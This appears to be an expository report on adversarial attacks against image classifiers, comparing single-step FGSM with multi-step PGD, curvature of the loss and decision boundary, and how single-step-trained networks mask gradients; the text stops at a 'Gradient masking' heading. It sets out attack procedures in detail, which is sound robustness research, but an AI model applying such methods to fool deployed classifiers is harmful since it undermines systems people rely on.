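# Decision-boundary smoothness beyond the gradient direction and robustness to multi-step attacks

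## Classifiers, gradients and the two kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model mislabels it. Most research has studied photographs, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Attackers who have a model's parameters (the "white-box" setting, assumed from here on) usually compute how the model's error varies with each pixel, then change the pixels in the direction that increases the error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fastest version, which does the calculation once and takes a single full-size step. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) took many small steps instead and repeated the calculation after each one. A closely related procedure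 from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) became the standard test of a defence.

Some classifiers withstand single-step attacks but fail against attacks that take many small steps. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on single-step attacks that could change the input by a large amount, and the networks showed no robustness to the multi-step attack. One proposed explanation is that the model is smooth along the direction of the single step but rough in other directions, where only an attack that changes course will find the errors.

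### The classifier, its loss and its boundary

A classifier takes an image $x$, which is a list of $d$ numbers, computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$, and predicts the class with the highest score. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, $d = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3072$. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the scores fit the true class $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $y$. Backpropagation, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights during training, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. This gradient points in the direction in which a very small change to the image increases the loss fastest.

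The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's top two classes have equal scores. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) defines $F(x) = f_i(x) - f_j(x)$ for a pair of classes $i$ and $j$, so the boundary between them is the surface $F(x) = 0$. This surface has one dimension fewer than the input space, and $\nabla F$ is perpendicular to it.

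How far an image lies from this surface is the length of the smallest change that alters the label:

$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that the label of } x + r \text{ differs from the label of } x.$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates it by replacing the classifier with its tangent at the current point, moving to the boundary of that linear classifier, and repeating until the label changes. This gives an upper bound, since a shorter route may exist. The search can also be restricted to a chosen set of directions. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines the distance within any subspace. For a single line, this is how far one must travel along direction $v$ before the label changes, which is at least $\Delta(x)$ and can be far greater.

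### One step and many steps

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change an attacker may make to the input, measured in a stated norm. In the maximum norm, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, so the permitted images fill a box around $x$. In the Euclidean norm, they fill a ball. A common maximum-norm budget for CIFAR-10 is 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, or 8/255 when pixel values are rescaled to 0–1.

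The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues follows from treating the loss as a linear function. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \nabla_x L \cdot \delta.$$

To make the last term as large as possible inside the box, the attacker moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient component:

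$$x_{\text{FGSM}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

FGSM finds the point of highest loss in the box if the loss is linear there. The attack's strength therefore depends on local linearity, meaning how well the gradient at an input predicts the loss throughout the box. *DeepFool* reports that on some datasets FGSM failed to fool the classifier on some images even with a very large $\epsilon$.

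Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same rule with a smaller step $\alpha$ and a fresh gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which moves a point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For a box, this means clipping each pixel. A pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value is set back to that limit, and a pixel outside the valid range is set to 0 or 255. In training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. Without projection, seven steps could move a pixel 14 units, so the attack can reach the edge of the box and still have steps left to change direction.

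Kurakin and colleagues started at the clean image. PGD usually starts at a random point in the box, because the loss has many local maxima there and the starting point affects which one the attack reaches. An attacker can also run PGD several times and keep the result with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts for each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. An attack that moves to a random point in the box, computes one gradient there and takes one step still counts as single-step. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2020) describes a popular training method that uses this attack.

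Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. A successful attack finds a perturbed input that the model misclassifies, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists within the budget. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the share of inputs that no attack within the budget can make the model misclassify.

### Training against an attack

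Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning problem. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the worst loss that any permitted perturbation can cause on one image. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to make this worst loss small on average over the data. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with an attack. Each update perturbs a batch of images against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Training with FGSM produces a single-step-trained model, and training with PGD produces a multi-step-trained one. A normally trained model is trained on clean data only.

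Danskin's theorem supports the procedure by showing that, for a smooth loss, the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a direction that reduces the whole objective. Real networks have kinks and real attacks find approximate maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that the adversarial loss falls steadily anyway. The main drawback is the extra computation, since seven-step PGD needs seven gradients to build each perturbation and FGSM needs one. This is why researchers keep returning to single-step training.

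When training uses an attack in place of the true maximum, it lowers the loss only where the attack lands, so a model can succeed either by becoming safe throughout the box or by making the attack land somewhere harmless. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that single-step training allows both solutions. The second is a form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead attacks although the model still misclassifies some inputs within the budget. Robustness to PGD can also collapse abruptly partway through single-step training, which is called catastrophic overfitting.

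### Curvature of the loss and curvature of the boundary

"Smooth" can describe two objects, the first of which is the loss as a function of the input. Its curvature comes from the input Hessian $H$, the $d \times d$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top H v$ is the rate at which the slope changes along $v$, and the eigenvalues of $H$ are the curvatures along a full set of perpendicular directions. If all the eigenvalues were zero everywhere within the budget, the loss would be linear there and FGSM would be exact.

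Measuring $H$ requires a choice of scale. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, compare gradients at two points a finite distance apart:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss with the label held fixed. They have a good reason to keep $h$ well above zero. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which makes the scores piecewise linear in the input, so the second derivatives of the scores are exactly zero inside each piece. All the bending happens where pieces meet, and an infinitesimal measurement would miss it. A reported curvature therefore describes the loss at one scale, and a different $h$ may give a different figure.

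The other object is the boundary itself. At a point $z$ on it, Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature along a tangent direction $v$ as

$$\kappa(z, v) = \frac{v^\top H_F v}{\|v\|_2^2 \, \|\nabla F(z)\|_2},$$

where $H_F$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score difference $F$. Geometrically, one slices the boundary with the plane that contains $v$ and the normal, and fits a circle to the resulting curve. The curvature is one over the circle's radius, up to a sign. A flat boundary has curvature 0 everywhere and a sphere of radius $R$ has curvature $1/R$. The sign depends on convention: for Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, positive curvature means that the boundary bows in towards the clean input.

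These two curvatures belong to different functions. Loss curvature describes the neighbourhood of the image in every direction, while boundary curvature describes a point some distance away and covers only directions along the boundary. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten can change the loss surface a great deal, but it leaves the classifier's answers and boundary unchanged. It also leaves $\kappa$ unchanged, because $H_F$ and $\nabla F$ both grow tenfold and the factor cancels. The size of the gradient does not determine how the boundary bends either. In a piecewise-linear network, the boundary consists of flat facets that meet at angles, and *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) proves that the gradient's norm alone does not determine those angles.

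The same vocabulary has a third use, which concerns the weights. Researchers who study generalisation often describe minima as "flat" or "sharp", and *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) defines sharpness through the worst loss $\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon)$ over small changes to the weights $w$. The expression looks like the inner maximum of adversarial training, but $\epsilon$ is added to the weights while the image stays fixed. *HERO* (2021), which penalises curvature with respect to the weights, also distinguishes its penalty from penalties on the input Hessian. Only curvature with respect to the input is relevant to this report.

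### Four properties that are easy to confuse

The claim that a model is "smooth" or "robust" around an image can mean several things. For a perturbation budget in the maximum norm, let $s = \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$ be the gradient direction at the clean image.

- Correct at the end point: the classifier answers $y$ at $x + \epsilon s$.
- Correct all along the gradient direction: the classifier answers $y$ at $x + k\epsilon s$ for every $k$ from 0 to 1.
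- Far from the boundary in many directions: for most directions $v$ in some stated set, one must travel a long way along $v$ before the label changes.
- Low curvature in many directions: the loss, or the boundary, bends little along most directions in some stated set.

FGSM tests only the end point of its step, so a model can classify that point correctly and still misclassify one halfway along the same line. Kim and colleagues measure how often this happens by checking 100 points between the clean image and the FGSM image. They count the images that the model classifies correctly at both ends but wrongly somewhere between. These errors lie along the gradient direction, so smoothness in other directions would not remove them.

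A classifier is robust to every attack within the budget only if it outputs $y$ at every point in the box, which is a stronger requirement than any item on the list. Being far from the boundary in many directions is not enough, and how far it falls short depends on how the directions are chosen. The same model can look robust along a thousand random directions and vulnerable along a thousand found by an attack. Low curvature describes only the boundary's shape, and a perfectly flat boundary can still pass very close to an image.

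### A perfectly smooth classifier that fails

A two-class linear classifier, which answers with the sign of $F(x) = w \cdot x + b$, illustrates the last point. All second derivatives of $F$ are zero, and the boundary is a hyperplane. *DeepFool*, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, gives the exact distance from $x$ to this boundary as $|F(x)| / \|w\|_2$ in the Euclidean norm and $|F(x)| / \|w\|_1$ in the maximum norm, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and grows with the number of pixels.

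Suppose a linear classifier takes CIFAR-sized inputs with pixel values from 0 to 1, each of its 3,072 weights is $+1$ or $-1$, and an image scores 30. The image's distance to the boundary in the maximum norm is $30/3072$, or about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale, well inside the usual budget of 8. In the Euclidean norm it is $30/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.54$. Fawzi and colleagues proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that for linear classifiers the distance in a random direction is of the order of $\sqrt{d}$ times the shortest distance. Here that is about 30, more than half the diagonal of the whole space of possible images, which is about 55. The boundary has no curvature and is far from the image in nearly every random direction, yet a change of under 1% of the pixel range in each pixel is enough to cross it.

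The same thing happens with real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale.

PGD would add nothing against such a model. The sign of the gradient is the same at every point, so enough small steps lead to the same corner of the box as one large step. The logistic loss does curve, but only along $w$, which does not change the gradient's direction. The two attacks therefore succeed or fail together, depending on how far the input is from the decision boundary. A model whose loss is close to linear throughout the perturbation budget should have similar accuracy under FGSM and PGD, but that accuracy could be high or near zero.

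Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. Later measurements suggest that this explanation is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculates exactly where a network passes from one linear piece to the next along a line. Clean images and their FGSM versions lay in different pieces, and the networks were markedly less linear along the gradient-based FGSM direction than along random ones.

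## Why many small steps find errors that one large step misses

A single step finds the highest loss within the budget when the loss is linear throughout it. If the budget is a box, it is enough that no component of the gradient changes sign inside the box. The loss then keeps rising as each pixel moves in the direction of its gradient's sign, so the corner that FGSM picks has the highest loss. A single step can miss the highest loss only if the gradient changes within the budget, and the input Hessian describes how it changes.

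### How curvature turns the gradient

Near an image $x$, the loss is approximately

$$\ell(x+r) \approx \ell(x) + g^\top r + \tfrac{1}{2} r^\top H r,$$

where $g$ is the gradient at $x$ and $H$ is the input Hessian. Differentiating gives the gradient at the displaced point, which is roughly $g + Hr$. A single-step attack uses $g$ and ignores $Hr$. The quadratic term that it leaves out grows with the square of the perturbation's length, while $g^\top r$ grows only in proportion, so one step does well on a small budget and may do badly on a large one.

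The vector $Hr$ has a part parallel to $g$, which makes the slope steeper or shallower, and a part perpendicular to $g$, which turns it. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, derive the size of the turn. For a short step of length $\alpha$ along a unit vector $v$,

$$1 - \cos(g, g') \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \, \frac{\|(Hv)_\perp\|^2}{\|g\|^2},$$

where $g'$ is the gradient after the step and $(Hv)_\perp$ is the part of $Hv$ perpendicular to $g$. The same curvature therefore turns a weak gradient further than a strong one. If the attack moves along $g$ and $g$ happens to be an eigenvector of $H$, the perpendicular part is zero and the gradient does not turn at all. Otherwise a multi-step attack, which recomputes the gradient after each short move, follows the turn, and a single-step attack carries straight on.

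### A worked example with two directions

Suppose that the loss depends on only two directions, and that its rise above the clean value is

$$q(r_1, r_2) = r_1 + \frac{\nu}{2} r_2^2.$$

At the clean image the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so $r_1$ is the gradient direction and $r_2$ is a non-gradient direction with curvature $\nu$. The attacker may move a Euclidean distance of 1, and the classifier errs once the loss has risen by 2. (The budget is Euclidean because taking signs, as FGSM does, would turn even a tiny second component into a full-size move and hide the gradual turn.)

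One full step along the gradient ends at $(1, 0)$, where the loss has risen by 1. This increase does not depend on $\nu$, so the single step fails no matter how strongly the loss curves.

To find the true maximum, note that the loss always rises with $r_1$, so the highest point lies on the edge of the budget, where $r_2^2 = 1 - r_1^2$. Substituting gives $r_1 + \frac{\nu}{2}(1 - r_1^2)$, which peaks at $r_1 = 1/\nu$ when $\nu$ is at least 1. Hence

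$$\max q = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \nu \le 1, \\ \dfrac{\nu}{2} + \dfrac{1}{2\nu} & \text{if } \nu > 1. \end{cases}$$

Setting the second expression equal to 2 gives $\nu^2 - 4\nu + 1 = 0$, whose relevant root is $\nu = 2 + \sqrt{3} \approx 3.73$. For $\nu$ between 1 and 3.73, the single step underestimates the worst loss but correctly finds no error, since none exists within the budget. From 3.73 upwards, errors exist to either side, and the single step misses them.

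When $\nu = 6$, the largest rise is 3.08. A multi-step attack starts at $(0, 0.1)$, takes steps of length 0.25 along the current gradient $(1, 6r_2)$, and projects any point outside the budget back to its edge.

| Steps taken | Position $(r_1, r_2)$ | Rise in loss | Angle of the gradient to the $r_1$ axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.00, 0.10) | 0.03 | 31° |
| 1 | (0.21, 0.23) | 0.37 | 54° |
| 2 | (0.36, 0.43) | 0.92 | 69° |
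| 3 | (0.45, 0.66) | 1.77 | 76° |
| 4, after projection | (0.49, 0.87) | 2.76 | 79° |

The fourth step produces the error. Each move sideways increases $6r_2$, which turns the gradient further sideways. More steps would move along the edge towards the maximum at about $(0.17, 0.99)$.

Some of this success comes from the starting point, since a lucky start can partly replace repeated gradient computations. One full-length step along the gradient from $(0, 0.1)$ ends, after projection, at $(0.81, 0.58)$ with a rise of 1.83, which is better than 1 but too small to cause an error. A single step from $(0, 0.2)$ would reach 2.64 and cause an error.

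### Why the starting point matters

An attack that starts on the $r_1$ axis never leaves it, because the gradient is $(1, 0)$ wherever $r_2 = 0$. It stops at $(1, 0)$ no matter how many steps it takes. An attack that starts very close to the axis moves away from it, but slowly. From $(0, 0.001)$, the rise is 1.97 after ten steps and passes 2 only on the eleventh, so a ten-step attack would find no error.

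In optimisation theory, finding the best value of a quadratic in a ball is called the trust-region subproblem. The example belongs to the "hard case" of this problem, in which the gradient is perpendicular to the direction of greatest curvature. *First-Order Methods for Nonconvex Quadratic Minimization* (Carmon and Duchi, 2020) studies gradient descent on this problem and on a close variant that penalises length instead of limiting it. For the variant, the paper's bound on the number of steps grows with the logarithm of $1/a$, where $a$ is the absolute cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction. The bound can become useless when $a$ is zero, so Carmon and Duchi add a small random perturbation to the problem to restore it.

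Random starts serve the same purpose. *Solving Trust Region Subproblems Using Riemannian Optimization* (2020) notes that, in the hard case, a search confined to the surface of the ball always ends at a non-optimal point if it starts on the gradient axis. *On globally solving nonconvex trust region subproblem via projected gradient method* (Song, Xia and Zheng, 2022) reports Beck and Vaisbourd's theorem that, in the hard case, a start drawn uniformly from the ball reaches the best point with probability one.

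But outside the hard case, a random start can do worse than starting at the centre. Song and colleagues give a two-variable problem in which a start at the centre is certain to reach the optimum, while only some of 200 random starts reached it and the rest got stuck at a saddle point. An evaluator therefore has reason to try both the clean image and several random starts.

Real networks usually differ somewhat from the exact hard case, in which the gradient is perpendicular to the most curved direction. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the absolute cosine between the two averaged 0.43 over 1,000 test images, against about 0.02 for two random directions. On a typical image, an attack that starts at the clean input therefore begins to turn on its own. On some images, though, the gradient could still be nearly perpendicular to the most curved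 direction.

During training, a random start has a different effect. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) shows that starting at a random point in the box, taking one step and clipping the result produces a shorter perturbation on average than plain FGSM. With a budget of 8/255 and the usual settings, its Euclidean length is about the same as that of a plain 7/255 FGSM step. To test whether length alone explained the benefit, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with a 7/255 step and no randomness, stopping early to avoid a collapse. Robust accuracy under a strong PGD attack was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for random starts and 36.4% for plain FGSM at the full 8/255. A shorter step stays where the linear approximation is more accurate, which fits the quadratic error term above.

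### Which non-gradient directions matter

In the example, the worst perturbation no longer points along the gradient once $\nu$ exceeds 1. For a general budget $\epsilon$ and gradient $g$, with curvature $\nu$ in one direction perpendicular to $g$ and none elsewhere, the condition becomes $\nu\epsilon > \|g\|$. The curvature must be positive because moving either way along a perpendicular direction lowers the loss if the curvature is negative and leaves it unchanged if the curvature is zero.

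Adding any number of flat directions to the example leaves the single step's result at 1 and the maximum for $\nu = 6$ at 3.08. With 3,070 of them, the example has as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image. A random perturbation of length 1 then has an average squared component of only 1/3072 along $r_2$, so it raises the loss by about 0.001 on average. Testing thousands of random directions would almost certainly find no error. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar imbalance in real networks, where only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large.

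Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, derive a bound that shows how each direction contributes. They work with the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest other score. If the margin is $t$ at the clean image and is approximately quadratic nearby, a perturbation $\delta$ cannot change the answer as long as

$$\sum_i |J_i|\,|\delta_i| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\lambda_i|\, y_i^2 < t,$$

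where $J$ is the margin's gradient, the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of its Hessian, and $y_i$ is the component of $\delta$ along the $i$-th eigenvector. An eigenvalue matters only to the extent that the perturbation points along its eigenvector, and an attacker can choose to point along the worst one.

Yu and colleagues propose the average size of the gradient entries and eigenvalues as an indicator of robustness, but an average can obscure curvature concentrated in a few directions. If the example's curvature of 6 is spread evenly over all 3,072 directions, the average eigenvalue stays the same, but the largest possible rise drops from 3.08 to about 1.001, and no error remains within the budget.

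### Evidence of turning in trained networks

If curvature causes the gap between the attacks' results, reducing curvature should narrow that gap. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared a normally trained network with the same network after extra training on adversarial examples, which greatly lowered the curvature of its loss. With a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. The gap shrank from about 38 points to 4, as the quadratic account predicts, although the extra training may have changed other properties too.

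Single-step training can increase the curvature of a network's loss. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), the loss of an FGSM-trained network ended up with 100 times the curvature of a PGD-trained one. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, compared the directions of the two attacks during catastrophic overfitting. Within 100 training batches, the cosine between the single-step direction and the ten-step PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00, and accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Even so, a three-step attack with steps of 2/255 left accuracy at 86%. Pan attributes this to gradient masking. Three such steps also move a pixel at most 6/255 from where it starts, so the attack was limited in distance as well as in how often it could change direction.

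Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, attribute the difference to curvature "along" the FGSM direction. They compute the length of $\nabla \ell(x + \epsilon s) - \nabla \ell(x)$, where $s$ is the sign of the gradient. This captures any change in the gradient between the two ends of the step, including in its direction. In their FGSM-trained network, this length jumped just as PGD accuracy collapsed. A low value is less informative. In the worked example, the equivalent quantity is zero for every $\nu$, because the gradient is constant along the $r_1$ axis and changes only off it.

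### Two other ways a single step can fail

*Batch-in-Batch* (2024) treats a large gap between single-step and ten-step success rates as a sign that the loss is not linear. That is sound, but the gap alone does not show that the gradient changed direction. A single step can also jump over an error that lies along its path, or rely on a gradient that is accurate only very close to the image.

Overshooting needs only one direction. Let the loss rise by $9t - 9t^2$ after a fraction $t$ of the full step. The rise exceeds 2 between one third and two thirds of the way, peaks at 2.25 halfway, and is back to zero at the end. Small steps find the error, and so would a single step of half the length. The curvature responsible is negative and lies along the gradient itself. Teymourian and colleagues calculate where the peak lies under the quadratic approximation. For a step $\alpha s$, it is at

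$$\alpha^* = \frac{\|g\|_1}{-s^\top H s} \quad \text{when } s^\top H s < 0,$$

and they use an estimate of this value to set the step size in training. They also found models that withstand FGSM at some step sizes and fail at smaller ones.

A step longer than $2\alpha^*$ leaves the loss lower than it was at the clean image. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that single-step training produces "abnormal" examples of this kind. The loss always rises at the start of an FGSM step, so it must peak somewhere between the clean image and an abnormal example, though the classifier may still be correct at that peak.

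The remaining failure comes from a small irregularity in the loss around the clean image. Suppose the loss rises steeply along $r_2$ almost everywhere, but a tiny bump centred on the clean image tilts the gradient there towards $r_1$. The bump can be very shallow, since only its slope matters. A single step from the clean image then goes the wrong way, although the attacker could find the right direction by computing the gradient just outside the bump. If the gradient is nearly constant across the rest of the budget, that one gradient is enough.

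Tramèr and colleagues tested this on an image classifier trained against single-step attacks. The standard single-step attack produced an error rate of 26.6%. When they used half the allowed perturbation for a random step before the gradient step, the error rate rose to 64.8%. Two gradient steps from the clean image produced 58.3%, so for this model a random first step was more useful than one along the local gradient. On the normally trained version of the network, the two-step attack was stronger, with an error rate of 86.3% compared with 80.0% for the attack with a random first step.

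## Models that learn to weaken the single-step attack

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had trained the classifier in that test to resist single-step attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Tramèr and colleagues investigated why it still failed against multi-step attacks. In a paper posted in 2017 and presented at ICLR in 2018, they introduced the idea that single-step robustness can hide errors in other directions.

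### A network that resists one step but not twenty

Kurakin and colleagues first trained an Inception v3 image classifier on FGSM examples. It scored 76.6% on clean images but 87.0% on FGSM images with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. They called this higher accuracy on attacked images "label leaking". FGSM uses the true label to build the perturbation, and they believed that the network had learned to recognise the label from the perturbation's simple pattern.

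They therefore switched to a single-step attack that never uses the true label. It takes the class $y_{LL}$ that the network considers least likely and moves the image towards it:

$$x_{LL} = x - \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big).$$

Each training batch was half these images and half clean ones. Networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget, so Kurakin and colleagues drew a new budget between 0 and 16 for each image. The multi-step version of the attack also targets the least likely class, but takes steps of size 1, up to 20 of them at the largest budget. Accuracy was as follows:

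| Budget | Normal training, one step | Single-step training, one step | Normal training, many steps | Single-step training, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 73.5% | 23.3% | 29.1% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 74.0% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 74.5% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 73.9% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Clean accuracy was about 78% for both networks. Training raised single-step accuracy almost to that level and did very little for multi-step accuracy.

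The single-step results for the trained network also suggest that the errors lie off the single step's path. All four budgets test points on the same line from the clean image, and accuracy is about 74% at each. If the single step were jumping over errors on that line, some of the shorter steps should have landed on them. Errors could still lie between the four tested points, but at a budget of 2 there is little room for them, and two or three small steps already cut accuracy to 29.1%.

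Kurakin and colleagues saw one reason for optimism in the black-box setting, where attackers lack a model's parameters and often compute a perturbation on a different model, hoping it transfers. Multi-step perturbations transferred poorly, so these attackers would have to rely on single-step ones, which the network seemed to resist.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

Single-step training lowers the loss only at the point $x_{\text{step}}$ where the attack lands. Tramèr and colleagues write the two ways in which a sufficiently flexible network can achieve this as conditions on the loss. The network can become robust, so that the loss is low everywhere in the box:

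$$L(\theta, x_{\text{step}}, y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0.$$

Or it can have a loss surface on which the attack does badly:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{step}}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a degenerate minimum. It exists because the attack depends on the weights being trained, so updating the weights changes both how the network classifies the perturbed image and which perturbed image the attack produces. They compare this solution to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

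Minimizing the training loss does not favor the robust solution over the degenerate one. Pan later moved a CIFAR-10 network's weights in a straight line from a robust setting to a collapsed one. Along the way, the single-step training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by more than two thirds. But the argument shows only that a degenerate solution exists, and whether training reaches it has to be measured.

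Tramèr and colleagues found that the single-step-trained network was producing weaker perturbations, as the degenerate solution predicts. Ordinary overfitting would be a simpler explanation, but a network that had only memorised how to handle its own perturbations would still produce ones that fool other networks. To test this, they transferred perturbations to a normally trained Inception v3, whose error rate on clean images was 22.0%. Perturbations from a normally trained Inception v4 raised its error rate to 43.8%, but those from the single-step-trained network raised it only to 36.4%.

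### What happened to the loss surface

Tramèr and colleagues then compared the loss surfaces of the normal and single-step-trained Inception v3. Over 1,000 test images, they measured the single-step attack's loss as a share of the maximum attainable loss, which they estimated with a multi-step attack. The share was 19% on the normal network and 7% on the single-step-trained one. They write "within 19%", but they treat the lower figure as the worse approximation, so the number must be the share reached. Both shares may be overestimates, since the true maximum may be higher than the multi-step attack found.

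The single-step and multi-step perturbations were also less aligned after single-step training. Their average cosine was 0.13 on the normal network (about 83°) and 0.02 on the trained one (about 89°), so they already pointed in very different directions before training.

The average norm of the gradient rose from 0.10 on the normal network to 0.17 on the trained one, so the loss had become steeper at the clean image. This rules out a flat loss around each image, which would also make a single step weak but would be a good sign. Despite the steeper slope, a step along the gradient reached a smaller share of the available loss.

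To see the shape directly, Tramèr and colleagues plotted the trained network's loss over a plane through the image, at the points

$$x + \epsilon_1 g + \epsilon_2 g^\perp.$$

Here $g$ is the sign of the network's own gradient, and $g^\perp$ is an orthogonal direction based on the signed gradient of another Inception model, chosen because perturbations from that model were already known to fool the trained network. The plots show sharp curvature close to the clean image, and the slope there is a poor guide to where the loss is high across the rest of the plane. These plots illustrate only a handful of images, so they show that a harmful orthogonal direction can exist alongside a misleading gradient, but not how many such directions there are.

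### Escaping with a random step

Tramèr and colleagues designed their randomised single-step attack to leave this sharply curved region before computing the gradient. It first moves every pixel by $\alpha$, up or down at random, to reach a point $x'$. It then computes one gradient there and spends the rest of the budget on it:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha) \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y)\big).$$

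They call this R+FGSM, and on ImageNet they used the version that aims at the least likely class, with $\alpha = \epsilon/2$.

On a linear loss, using half the budget for random signs would make the attack weaker. Each pixel would end up either a full $\epsilon$ away in the direction of the gradient's sign or back where it started, with equal probability. On average the loss would rise by $\frac{\epsilon}{2}\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, which is half of what FGSM achieves. The random step can only help if the gradient at $x'$ is much more useful than the gradient at $x$.

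It did help. The next table gives error rates at a budget of 16 for the two Inception v3 networks and for Inception ResNet v2, a larger architecture that Tramèr and colleagues trained in the same two ways.

| Attack | Inception v3, normal | Inception v3, single-step-trained | Inception ResNet v2, normal | Inception ResNet v2, single-step-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
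| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| One gradient step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

The random step strengthened the attack on every network, including the normally trained ones. Tramèr and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss is generally less smooth close to the data. The error rate rose by 38 percentage points on the single-step-trained Inception v3, compared with 10 on the normally trained version.

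The last two attacks in the table differ only in their first half-step, and on the single-step-trained Inception v3 the random half-step worked better than the one along the gradient. A random direction in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so to a first approximation it moves the attack to a new point without changing the loss. A step along the gradient can actually lower the loss. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found that this happened in a network trained by Kurakin's method when the step followed the clean image's gradient direction and the perturbation size was between about 1 and 3. The paper offers this as an explanation of label leaking, which it also observed when the attack did not use the true label. The training procedure may also make the gradient half-step less effective. Because Kurakin and colleagues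 varied the budget, the network was trained on points like the one halfway along the gradient line, but not on the points that a random step reaches.

This result held for only one of the two trained networks. On the single-step-trained Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps still beat the random start, by 41.6% to 37.5%. Its gradient had become less useful but was still better than a random step.

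### Gradient masking

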